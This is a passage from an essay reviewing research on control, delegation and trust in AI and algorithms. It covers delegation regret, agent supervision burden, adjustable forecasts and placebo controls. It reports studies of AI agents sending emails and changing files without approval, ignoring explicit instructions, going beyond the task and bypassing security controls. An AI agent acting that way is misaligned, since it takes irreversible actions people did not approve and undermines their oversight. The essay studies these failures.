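All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret," in which people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. It also occurred in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

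One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The agent followed the instruction, but the student had given it before the email existed. For some people, advance permission may not be enough when an action is hard to undo. A preview would let them change the email before it is sent, although an approval step gives them influence only if they use it.

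The email also received the lowest success rating, so some students may have been unhappy with what it said. This weakens the case that people feel regret even when the agent does the work well. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people object when an action is irreversible and visible to others, even if the stakes are moderate, but they acknowledge that their five tasks can't separate these factors. They treated the assignment task as having the highest stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and submitted nothing, so students had less reason to want it to ask.

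The researchers identified regret from written comments and did not measure wellbeing. One student called it "scary" to see the agent send emails and change files without permission, but there is no evidence that such feelings lasted. The agent worked with a test email account and fictional documents, so students might react more strongly if a real professor received a message they had never read.

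### Agents that need babysitting

Some agents need so much watching that delegating to them saves little work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them focused on coding. One user said that babysitting most of an agent's actions took several times longer than doing the job alone.

The researchers used an AI model to find posts in which an agent had not handled a task as the user expected, and it identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The most common was continuing without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Agents went beyond the task in 7.5% of failures and took consequential actions without asking in 4.2%. Only 1.2% involved agents asking for permission they didn't need.

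These figures do not measure how often agents fail, since people are more likely to post about frustrating or unusual experiences. They also do not measure how many people miss doing the work themselves, because the researchers looked only for problems with the agent's conduct.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of these failures. On a five-point scale, users gave bypassing security controls an average severity of 4.24, compared with 1.93 for asking unnecessary questions. Most people would apparently rather have an agent that interrupts them too often than one that oversteps. Users also tended to rate the more serious failures as less noticeable (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types), so someone supervising an agent may worry even when all seems well.

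Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had not, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to deal with such failures. But the sample was of frequent users, so it would have left out people who gave up on agents after a bad experience. The ratings also don't measure how the failures affected anyone's wellbeing.

People may also tolerate an AI's failures because it gives them more control elsewhere. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her an investor presentation, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other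 parts of her life. A parent in Singapore who had used AI to learn about autism services said, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control."

This fits Bandura's idea that people can gain influence through a capable proxy. However, some participants feared becoming dependent on AI. Everyone in the study also used chatbots daily, so it left out people who had stopped because they felt less in control. The study also covered only chatbots, which mostly give advice and leave the person to act.

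### The work of supervising agents

Supervising agents can be tiring even for people who are glad to delegate. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who used AI coding agents. 83% said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said they made coding more enjoyable. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding included reviewing code they had not written and keeping track of changes across files and agents.

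Half the developers reported both a lighter workload and at least five demanding supervision activities. This is possible because an agent can save the developer hours of typing but leave them with the hardest judgments. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes engineers who put their main effort into comparing several plausible solutions and discarding most of them, rather than writing code.

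Wu and colleagues also asked about job satisfaction and self-doubt, which are closer to wellbeing than preferences are. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that agents had reduced their job satisfaction (a correlation of 0.34) and that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (0.37). Monitoring may not have caused the dissatisfaction, since people who already dislike their jobs may find every part of them more demanding.

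About half of the developers also said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. Even a perfect agent would not remove this reason, because people have to do the work themselves to practice a skill.

Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, looked for signs of strain in brain activity. Eleven students programmed for 20 minutes with a chatbot that suggested changes and for another 20 with an agent that edited the files itself. The researchers estimated mental effort from the ratio of two kinds of brain waves. When students worked on their own projects, the ratio was about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and 2.0 times with the chatbot. A separate measure meant to capture motivation stayed near neutral with the agent but suggested more engagement with the chatbot.

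Schutz and colleagues call the lack of engagement "interest atrophy," but their evidence is very thin. Each student used only one of the tools on their own project, and some recordings failed, so these figures compare three people using the agent with six others using the chatbot. The researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance. A 20-minute session also cannot show that anyone's interest atrophied.

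Supervising several agents at once adds the work of switching between them, though better software may help. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for coordinating coding agents. With it, people ran an average of 3.25 agents at a time, about one more than without it, and completed more work. Their average rating of how in control they felt was 4.31 with the tool and 3.94 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

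Outside the laboratory, people who oversee several agents seem to be at particular risk of mental fatigue. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about fatigue from using or overseeing too much AI. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and the risk was highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. ITPro reports that the rate was 18% in software development and 26% in marketing, and that some workers described a "buzzing feeling" or headaches. The researchers asked whether people had ever experienced this fatigue, so the figures don't show how many experience it regularly. Workers may also find it hard to tell whether AI or a heavy workload caused it.

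A person with several agents may feel that the agents are in charge, because the day goes to reviewing one agent's finished work, giving another the answer it needs to continue, and dealing with a third that has stopped. Employers can also pressure people to use AI. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* describes organizations that reward employees for how much AI output they produce or how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) they use. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey complained that AI added more work than it saved, but that "we are very pressured to use it."

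The demand-control model suggests that it matters whether workers can choose how many agents they run. A freelance developer who feels overwhelmed can pause two agents and carry on with one. An employee whose manager counts tokens may have to keep them all running, which makes the job more like that of a warehouse worker whose scanner sets the pace.

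## Does having a say over an AI system make people trust it?

People are usually more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly, but it is less clear that they trust it more. Someone might accept an AI system's help because they can correct it, while still expecting it to make mistakes.

### When trust is warranted

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something because one expects a good outcome. Reliance is behavior, such as following advice or handing over a task. A claims handler may distrust a piece of software but rely on it because her employer requires it, and a traveler may trust an AI agent but still book her own hotel because she enjoys choosing.

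In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible. Trust is warranted when it depends on how trustworthy the system is, so it should fall if the system gets worse. When trust doesn't match the system, people miss the benefits of a good one or accept the mistakes of a bad one. Irlenbusch adds that refusing to use AI isn't always an error, because some people object on principle to a machine making certain decisions.

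*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a possible case of too much trust. In Catalonia, prison staff use software called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it identifies as likely to reoffend do so. Staff may have good reason to agree with most of its other assessments, and some may agree because it takes less effort. But if they trusted the software more, they would probably correct even fewer of its mistakes.

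### The adjustable forecasts

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people. It is especially common after people see an algorithm make a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be less reluctant if they could change an algorithm's forecasts.

Participants predicted how real high school students had ranked on a math test, on a percentile scale, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made the same predictions and was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, which the researchers told participants. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. Before making 20 forecasts, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count. The researchers randomly varied what people could do with the model's forecasts if they chose them:

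| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | 68% |

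People in a fourth laboratory group weren't asked to choose whether to use the model. They saw all its forecasts and could use them as they liked. In both experiments, people who could make changes were more accurate on average than those who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model.

An earlier draft of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports a similar result for a different task, in which 1,040 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 75% or 77% when they could. But people who could change ten forecasts by any amount were no more accurate than those who could change none, partly because some of their changes were large.

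These results show that people relied on the model more, but not that they trusted it more. In the laboratory and online experiments with student rankings, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the groups did not differ notably in their confidence in the model or in how accurate they thought it was.

A third published experiment did find a difference in trust. The researchers assigned 818 people a method for making their first ten forecasts. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method, and the 10-percentile limit did not significantly affect their satisfaction.

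Participants then learned how accurate their first forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way. The people who had been able to adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves.

However, those who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they received no feedback on their ability. The others may have gained respect for the model because they learned how hard the task was, rather than because they had a say. This could also explain why trust did not differ in the earlier experiments, where everyone made forecasts.

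### A modest say or a token one?

A small allowance worked about as well as a large one, possibly because people value a modest but real say, such as the chance to fix a forecast that looks slightly wrong. Or they may respond to being offered a say at all, even if it hardly affects the result.

The people who could adjust the model's forecasts by only 2 percentiles had very little influence. Even perfect adjustments could reduce their average error by at most 2 percentiles, and the model was typically off by 17.5. Their bonus rose by 10 cents for each 5-percentile improvement, so adjusting could earn them at most 10 cents, and often nothing. Yet 68% of them chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

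People also seem to have scaled their adjustments to the limit the researchers set, which suggests that they were not just correcting errors they had noticed. Those who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by 5.0 on average. With limits of 5 and 2, the averages were 2.6 and 1.3. If people had a fixed idea of how wrong the model was, those with the tightest limit should usually have used all of it.

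But participants chose a method before making any forecasts, so they may have overestimated how much 2 percentiles would matter. With only about 200 people in each group, the 3-point gap between the largest and smallest allowances has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 12 points, so a larger allowance could still have had a moderate advantage.

People also prefer adjustable forecasts when the forecasts come from another person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a previous participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Being able to adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the other person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%. People may dislike committing to any imperfect advice before they have seen it. Simmons recommends against presenting the use of an algorithm as all or nothing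 (*Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Knowledge at Wharton).

A sense of control can also make people more willing to share personal data. Irlenbusch describes a large field experiment in which consent forms that offered more information and control led people to permit more uses of their data. They may have understood the consequences better, or the appearance of control may have reassured them. Placebo sliders, which have no effect, are one way to test whether the appearance of control is enough.

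### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared two kinds of control. Outcome control is a say in how to use a model's predictions, as in the original experiments. Process control is a say in how the model is built, such as which information and training algorithm it uses.

The researchers recruited participants through two websites for paid online tasks and only partly confirmed the original finding about outcome control. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them choose the model's inputs did not. People with both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one.

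These results fit neither explanation neatly. If any token of control were enough, choosing the inputs should have helped too, and if people wanted as much real influence as possible, both kinds of control should have worked better than one. It may matter whether people believe a particular choice will improve the predictions. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, another account of the same research, concludes that involving users does not always make them rely on a model more.

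A newer replication found an effect close to the original. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and time of day. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The researchers also showed some people graphs of how each factor affected the predictions, but this made little difference. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not.

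The replication is better evidence for the effect of a substantial say than for that of a token one. An adjustment of 50 bicycles is large when average demand is 190 an hour and the model's average error is 80. Of the 68 people who predicted rentals more accurately than the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so some people may have improved on the model's predictions. But over only 20 predictions, some would have beaten the model by luck.

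*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a smaller effect in an experiment with 292 people. Participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to monitor and adjust the recommendations raised this by 7 percentage points. The effect may be smaller because participants could also adjust the other person's recommendations, which would have made both options more attractive.

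Participants used the algorithm more when they could adjust its recommendations, but overall accuracy fell. They were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and having a say didn't help them recognize when their trust was unwarranted.

The models in the original experiments and in Bohlen and colleagues' replication each produced a single number, which is easy to adjust. A small adjustment to a chatbot's essay or an AI agent's hour of work is harder to define. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) studies how language models, rather than people, treat algorithms and human experts, so it does not show whether having a say makes people trust a language model.

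### Trust in the AI or confidence in oneself?

*Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents* (Gong and Gong, 2026) suggests that control may not make an AI agent seem more reliable. Gong and Gong surveyed 312 people in China who use AI for software development but are not professional developers. They measured felt agency by asking whether people could interrupt the agent, change parts of its output and control the direction of the result.

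Gong and Gong then used mediation analysis to test whether felt agency led to trust by making the agent seem more reliable. The indirect effect through perceived reliability was about 0.07 (0.091 × 0.716) and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). It was much weaker than the corresponding effects of understanding the agent's reasoning (0.43) and believing that it followed one's intentions (0.34).

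Having control over an AI system may make people more confident in themselves rather than more trusting of the system. A person who can stop an agent and fix its code may expect the project to succeed because of their own corrections, not because the agent is good. Having to make those corrections could also remind them that the agent isn't reliable.

However, people in the survey who felt more agency also trusted the agent more. The correlation was 0.23, which is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large. The analysis did not test for a direct link between agency and trust, only for one that ran through reliability. One of the three trust questions also asked whether the agent was reliable, which would strengthen the apparent link between reliability and trust.

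Gong and Gong asked whether people could do the task without AI and judge its output for themselves. Answers to these questions were almost unrelated to felt agency (a correlation of −0.015), which gives no support to the idea that control raises self-confidence. But they did not measure people's confidence that they could get a good result by correcting the agent, which may differ. Someone who can't write a program alone might still feel able to get a working one by telling an agent what to fix.

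Self-confidence is also easy to mistake for distrust of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of failing to follow correct algorithmic advice was 45.1% in the general public and 44.4% at West Point, the American military academy. The study counts this as algorithm aversion, but acknowledges that people may have kept their first answer because they were sure of it. People this sure might also reject correct advice from a colleague.

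### Does lost control lower trust, or does distrust make lost control hurt?

Surveys often find that people who feel less in control also trust a system less, but either could cause the other. A worker might distrust scheduling software because she has no say in her schedule. Or she might distrust it because of its mistakes, and mind losing her say only because she expects a bad schedule.

The forecasting experiments provide some evidence that having control leads to trust. Because the researchers randomly chose who could make changes, existing distrust can't explain why people without a say were less satisfied. But satisfaction isn't the same as trust, and the clearest difference in trust came from the experiment where the groups received different feedback. Massey and Simmons describe schools that were free to change a model's output. Staff were skeptical at first but eventually used the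 model almost unchanged. They may have come to trust it because they had a say, or because they saw that it worked.

Trust may also affect how much people mind losing control. According to the minimax hypothesis, people should mind giving up control less when they believe the other party is more reliable. Trust can change without any change in control. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that emphasizing an algorithm's ability to learn reduces this aversion. Better information might therefore help people accept a system they can't override.

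Doubts about ability don't explain all aversion to algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) distinguishes people who think an algorithm is less capable from people who dislike choosing one regardless of its ability. Evidence that an algorithm is accurate might reassure the first group but do little for the second.

An experiment could separate the two directions by varying trust and control independently. Everyone would use the same AI scheduling system. Half would first see its schedules work well for a while, and half would see them work badly. Within each half, the researchers would randomly let some people change their schedules and give others no say. They would then measure trust and distress.

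If losing control lowers trust, people without a say should trust the system less than people with one, even after seeing the same record. If distrust makes losing control more painful, taking away the say should cause more distress among those who saw the bad record:

extra harm from distrust = harm of losing the say after a bad record − harm of losing the say after a good record

Suppose losing a say over the system raises distress by 3 points on a ten-point scale after the bad record and by 1 point after the good one. The extra harm from distrust would then be 2 points. The experiment might show both that losing control reduces trust and that lower trust makes the loss more upsetting.

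People with a say might also get better schedules, which could itself increase trust. The researchers could therefore pair each person who has a say with someone who doesn't and give both the same final schedule, as Seligman and Maier matched the shocks their dogs received. Everyone would also need to try making schedules and get feedback on them first, so that both groups knew how hard the task is and differed only in their control.

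## Do controls that change nothing make people feel better?

A control that does nothing can make people calmer or more satisfied, but probably less often than psychologists once thought. The best evidence for a benefit comes from old stress experiments in which people believed they could shorten electric shocks. Newer and much larger experiments with lotteries and social media feeds have found little or no benefit.

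Placebo controls are common outside the laboratory. CNN's *Illusion of control* describes crosswalk buttons and elevator "close door" buttons that may have no effect. Ellen Langer, who co-wrote the nursing home study with the plants, told CNN that such buttons "do have a psychological effect." Placebo controls are even easier to build in software, because users can rarely check whether a slider or a preferences page has changed what an algorithm does.

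### False control and unused control

Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in 1975 for people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket, and others took the one the seller handed them. When Langer later asked what they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. She inferred that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win, although every ticket had the same chance.

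Geer, Davison and Gatchel reported in 1970 that a false belief in control could reduce stress. Volunteers received six-second electric shocks and pressed a switch as each one began. The researchers then told half of them that pressing quickly enough would cut the shocks to three seconds, and the other half only that the shocks would be shorter. Everyone received three-second shocks however fast they pressed. Those who believed they were shortening the shocks showed less arousal, measured by how well their skin conducted electricity.

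These volunteers had no influence over the length of the shocks, which were certain to be short whether they pressed quickly or slowly. But because the shocks did get shorter, nobody had a reason to doubt the switch. The experiment shows that false control can calm people when things go as they hope, but not how the volunteers would have felt if they had pressed as fast as they could and the shocks had stayed as long as before.

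Glass and Singer ran experiments in which they exposed people to noise. *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating* (Klein, Faraday and Quigley, 2004) summarizes the results. After the noise, people were less tolerant of frustration, less persistent and worse at tasks, but these aftereffects were weaker among those who believed they could control the noise. According to a retelling in Squash Magazine's *Will's World Control* (2011), the researchers told half the students that they could press a switch if the noise really bothered them, and almost nobody pressed it.

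A control can be real even if nobody uses it. If the switch worked, the noise was certain to stop if a student pressed it and certain to continue otherwise, so each student had the maximum possible influence even without pressing it. On the minimax hypothesis, it would also have been reasonable for them to feel calmer, since a working switch limits how bad things can get even if it is never used. The volunteers in the shock experiment, by contrast, were calmer because they falsely believed they had control.

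Some of the benefit in the noise experiments may come from predictability rather than control. Klein and colleagues note that the aftereffects were also weaker when the noise was predictable, which resembles the finding that nursing home residents benefited from knowing when visitors would come. Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977) gave people control over when an unpleasant noise started, when it stopped, or both. The more control people had, the fewer errors they made during the noise and the longer they persisted at a task afterwards. But the people who controlled when the noise started also knew when to expect it.

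### Does choosing make people feel luckier?

Langer's lottery result has other explanations. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) points out that the tickets in her studies carried different football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose their ticket may have liked it more. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it won. Either reason could lead them to ask a higher price without feeling more likely to win.

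Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and committed to their main analyses in advance. In the first seven, some people chose their lottery numbers or colors, and others received random ones. Those who chose were no more confident of winning and did not bet significantly more. In one experiment, where people could bet up to 50 cents, both groups bet an average of 21 cents.

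The next two experiments used chocolates that looked identical. People who picked one in the laboratory rated their satisfaction after eating it at 7.11 out of 9, not significantly different from the 7.00 given by people who received one at random. When another 152 people could either pick a chocolate or get a random one, 69% preferred the random one. People may pay to keep a choice that affects what they get, as they did in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, without caring much about choosing between things that look the same.

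Two more experiments tested whether these measures could detect the effect of a choice that mattered. Some people chose among lottery numbers with different odds or chocolates with labeled flavors:

| Average response | People who chose | People who didn't choose |
|---|---|---|
| Bet, all numbers equally likely to win | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Bet, numbers with different odds | 25 cents | 20 cents |
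| Expected satisfaction, unlabeled chocolates | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Expected satisfaction, labeled chocolates | 7.84 | 6.04 |

Choosing made a clear difference only when it helped people get something better.

Four further experiments did seem to show an illusion. When one of three boxes contained a prize, choosers put their chance of winning at 35.6% on average, compared with 32.1% for people with a randomly assigned box. But this can happen even if choosing has no effect on anyone's beliefs. Suppose one person in five thinks from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while everyone else thinks the boxes are equally likely. If people choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate is:

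0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 36.7%

If the boxes are assigned at random, the believers' estimates average 33.3%, the same as everyone else's. The choosers then appear about 3 points more optimistic, although nobody has changed their mind.

The last two experiments checked for this by asking some people about the boxes before they had one. Although the researchers had told everyone that the boxes were equally likely to win, 33% of people in one experiment and 26% in the other already disagreed. If choosing created an illusion, it should have made people more confident in the box they thought likeliest to win. But the average probability they gave that box was 39.9% before choosing and 38.4% after in one experiment, and 38.0% before and 37.3% after in the other.

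This is strong evidence that a choice with no effect on the outcome does not make people feel luckier. But none of the experiments involved a threat, so they don't contradict the finding that false control can calm people who are expecting a shock. Klusowski and colleagues also leave open whether competition, familiarity or active involvement could create an illusion of control even though choice does not.

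### The slider that shuffled the feed

Social media feeds are a closer comparison to everyday AI, because an algorithm decides what people see and they can't easily judge whether a setting has changed it. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues reported that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues tried to find out what caused this effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). They put the gain from a placebo slider at about one point on a seven-point scale.

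Hsu and colleagues had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity. Others had an identical-looking slider that divided the posts into seven random batches, so moving it changed the posts on the screen but not how popular they were. The rest had either no setting or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Everyone then rated how satisfied they were and how much in control they felt.

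Satisfaction differed most between the group with the working slider and the group with a shuffled feed and no slider. That difference was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale and was very unlikely to exceed 0.45. The estimated benefit of the fake slider over no slider was therefore at most 0.13 points, far below the original one-point gain.

The experiment tested four explanations for the placebo effect. Each makes a different prediction, which the researchers checked by estimating how much the odds of a high rating changed (a ratio of 1 means no change):

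| Explanation | Prediction | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people think the slider will help, so they see an improvement | People who use the fake slider feel more in control, and are therefore more satisfied | 1.5 for feeling in control |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | People who use the swap button are more satisfied | 1.0 for satisfaction |
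| Sovereignty: people value having a control available | People feel more in control even if they leave the slider alone | 0.91 for feeling in control |
| Randomness: shuffled posts are more varied or surprising | People prefer a shuffled feed even without a slider | 0.96 for satisfaction |

The evidence still supported only the expectations explanation. People who used the fake slider had an estimated 12% chance of giving a high rating for control, compared with 8% for those who didn't, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Only 28% of people given the fake slider used it, so even a real benefit to those who did would have had little effect on the group's average.

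Expectations are the best remaining explanation, but the evidence for them is tentative. The plausible range for the ratio of 1.5 ran from 0.98 to 2.0, which just includes 1, or no effect. Participants also chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers didn't adjust for. The experiment didn't test expectations directly. Hsu and colleagues did not ask people what they expected, because the question itself can change expectations.

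In a follow-up, 123 people browsed their own Twitter feeds, and average satisfaction was again about the same with and without a slider. People with a slider tended to feel more in control even if they never used it, but only those who used it reported more enjoyment. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have understood the question about control differently, with non-users meaning that they could have changed the feed and users that they had changed it.

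The original study may have found a larger effect because its feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, which may have been useful even if they were random. In the newer experiment, people could find more posts by scrolling. If so, the original slider was not a pure placebo, because it let people see more posts even though it didn't affect how popular those posts were. The adjustable forecasts described earlier also differ from placebo controls, since even a 2-percentile adjustment changed the forecast.

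A minute of browsing can't show what would happen over months or when more is at stake. *The illusion of control* looked at how people managed their own feeds and found that existing controls made little difference to their satisfaction. People often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past unwanted posts.

### Higher expectations can backfire

In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) had people rate identical posts from a fictional platform, and offered half of the people a filter for toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. But people who turned it on rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it. They may have judged the posts more strictly because they expected the filter to remove anything unpleasant, or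 they may have been trying to train the algorithm with their ratings.

Sham AI help can make people rate their own work more highly without improving it. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty by watching them through a webcam. In one experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed AI. They rated their performance higher when they believed they had its help, but their error rate did not change significantly.

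### Being heard after the decision

Having a voice means being able to state one's views to whoever is making a decision. Like an empty choice, it can leave the outcome unchanged. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley set people a work goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, others only afterwards, and a third group had no say. People thought the procedure was fairest when they spoke before the decision, but speaking afterwards still seemed fairer than not speaking.

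People who spoke after the experimenter had set the goal had no influence over it, so influence can't be the only reason people value giving their opinion. They may also take being listened to as a sign of respect. This didn't require deceiving them, since they knew the experimenter had already decided. A manager could similarly tell warehouse workers that next week's schedule is final and still ask what they think of it.

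But people who have a say and still get an unfair outcome can resent it more than people who never had a say. Robert Folger and colleagues described this "frustration effect" in 1979. It occurred when people learned that someone else also thought the outcome was unfair. Workers who compare schedules could easily be in this position. If they enter their preferences into the software every week and all discover that it never follows them, they may end up angrier than if they had not been asked.

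Some evidence suggests that a formal right to object is not enough to make an automated system seem fair. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) found that appeals against content moderation decisions did not make people see the system as fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, even though users had called for humans to review automated decisions. One reason could be that people who appeal online have no sign that anybody has listened. When Vaccaro asked people to imagine a better process, they wanted representation, help with their argument, easier access and compassion.

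### What happens when people find out?

People may take a long time to notice that a control does nothing, because they tend to explain away its failures. In *The illusion of control*, users often blamed themselves when the feed did not match their expectations, whether the control worked or behaved randomly. This self-blame could be harmful where the results matter more. A courier who keeps adjusting a fake "preferred areas" setting but still gets distant jobs might conclude that she is bad at using the app. If nothing she tries helps, her situation starts to resemble that of the dogs whose panel did nothing.

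There is little direct evidence about how people react when they learn that a control is fake. The closest case is Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, in which the company altered people's news feeds to see whether this affected their emotions. Hallinan and colleagues report that The Guardian polled its readers after the study appeared in 2014, and 84% of respondents said they had lost trust in Facebook, while 66% were considering closing their accounts. Angry readers were probably more likely to respond, and those considering closing their accounts may not have done so. The experiment also involved secret changes to the feed rather than a fake control, although in both cases a company misleads people about what it shows them.

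Discovering one fake control could also make people doubt the real ones. Hsu and colleagues call this a possible "nocebo effect," in which low expectations make a working setting less satisfying. Some people already expect to see personalized ads even after turning them off. If a delivery company's couriers learn that one setting is fake, they may stop using others that would help them.

### Can the deception be justified?

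The main argument for placebo controls is that some people would want to be deceived. Adar, Tan and Teevan, whose work Hsu and colleagues discuss, call this benevolent deception. A player might be glad that a power-up that does nothing made a game more exciting, and few people would feel wronged by a placebo elevator button that made them slightly less impatient. A 2013 survey on medical placebos, cited by Hsu and colleagues, gives this argument some support. In it, 76% of people considered a placebo treatment acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% said it was never acceptable.

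The opposing argument is that deceiving people takes a decision away from them, even when it makes them feel better. People who believe a fake setting works have no reason to complain, switch to another service or ask for a real one. An employer could use a fake scheduling preference to avoid giving workers any say over their hours. Staff who formally approve AI decisions they have no time to examine may be in a similar position. The American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit doctors from giving a placebo without the patient's informed consent, partly because of concerns about autonomy and trust.

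Fake controls can also lead people to take risks. Hsu and colleagues cite evidence that people share more personal information when they have more detailed control over who sees it. If the control is fake, they share that information without the protection they expect. Facebook, for example, let users restrict information to "Friends Only" but still shared it with outside apps that their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. American regulators can act against practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and EU rules prohibit practices that seriously impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions.

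Hsu and colleagues conclude that placebo controls on social media are rarely ethical, but describe possible exceptions. For example, a platform might only pretend to comply when someone with an eating disorder keeps asking for more dieting videos, on the grounds that the person would endorse this to protect their health. But if the person would endorse it, the platform could ask for permission in advance, when they are well, and avoid the deception. If they would refuse, the platform is overriding their wishes and needs a stronger justification than their supposed consent.

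Telling people that a control does nothing might not remove its benefit. Hsu and colleagues note that medical placebos can still help patients who know what they are taking, and people in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment valued speaking even though the decision was final. Nobody has shown that this holds for a slider that openly does nothing, and if expectations explain the benefit, it may well disappear once people know.

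Raising satisfaction with a feed by 0.13 points or less is a poor reason to lie to people. False control might help people more when they are frightened, as in the shock experiment, but they are then also more likely to rely on it. A fake stop button in a robotaxi might calm passengers on an ordinary ride, but it would fail a passenger who needed to get out. A working button would stop the car and could reassure passengers just as well.

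## Do designs that keep people involved reduce the harm?

People who help shape a piece of work tend to be more satisfied with it than people who only approve what an AI system produces, and they often feel more ownership of it. It is unclear whether this protects their wellbeing, because most experiments cover a few short tasks. Involvement also takes effort and can make the result worse. At work, having a say in how management software operates seems to protect people more than knowing how it operates, though the evidence comes mainly from surveys.

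### Three ways to write a story with AI

Kartik Hosanagar and Daehwan Ahn compared three designs in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*. They asked 285 students to write two 1,000-word stories, one without AI on the first day and one with ChatGPT 3.5 on the second. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to a design:

| Design | Idea and outline | Draft and edits |
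|---|---|---|
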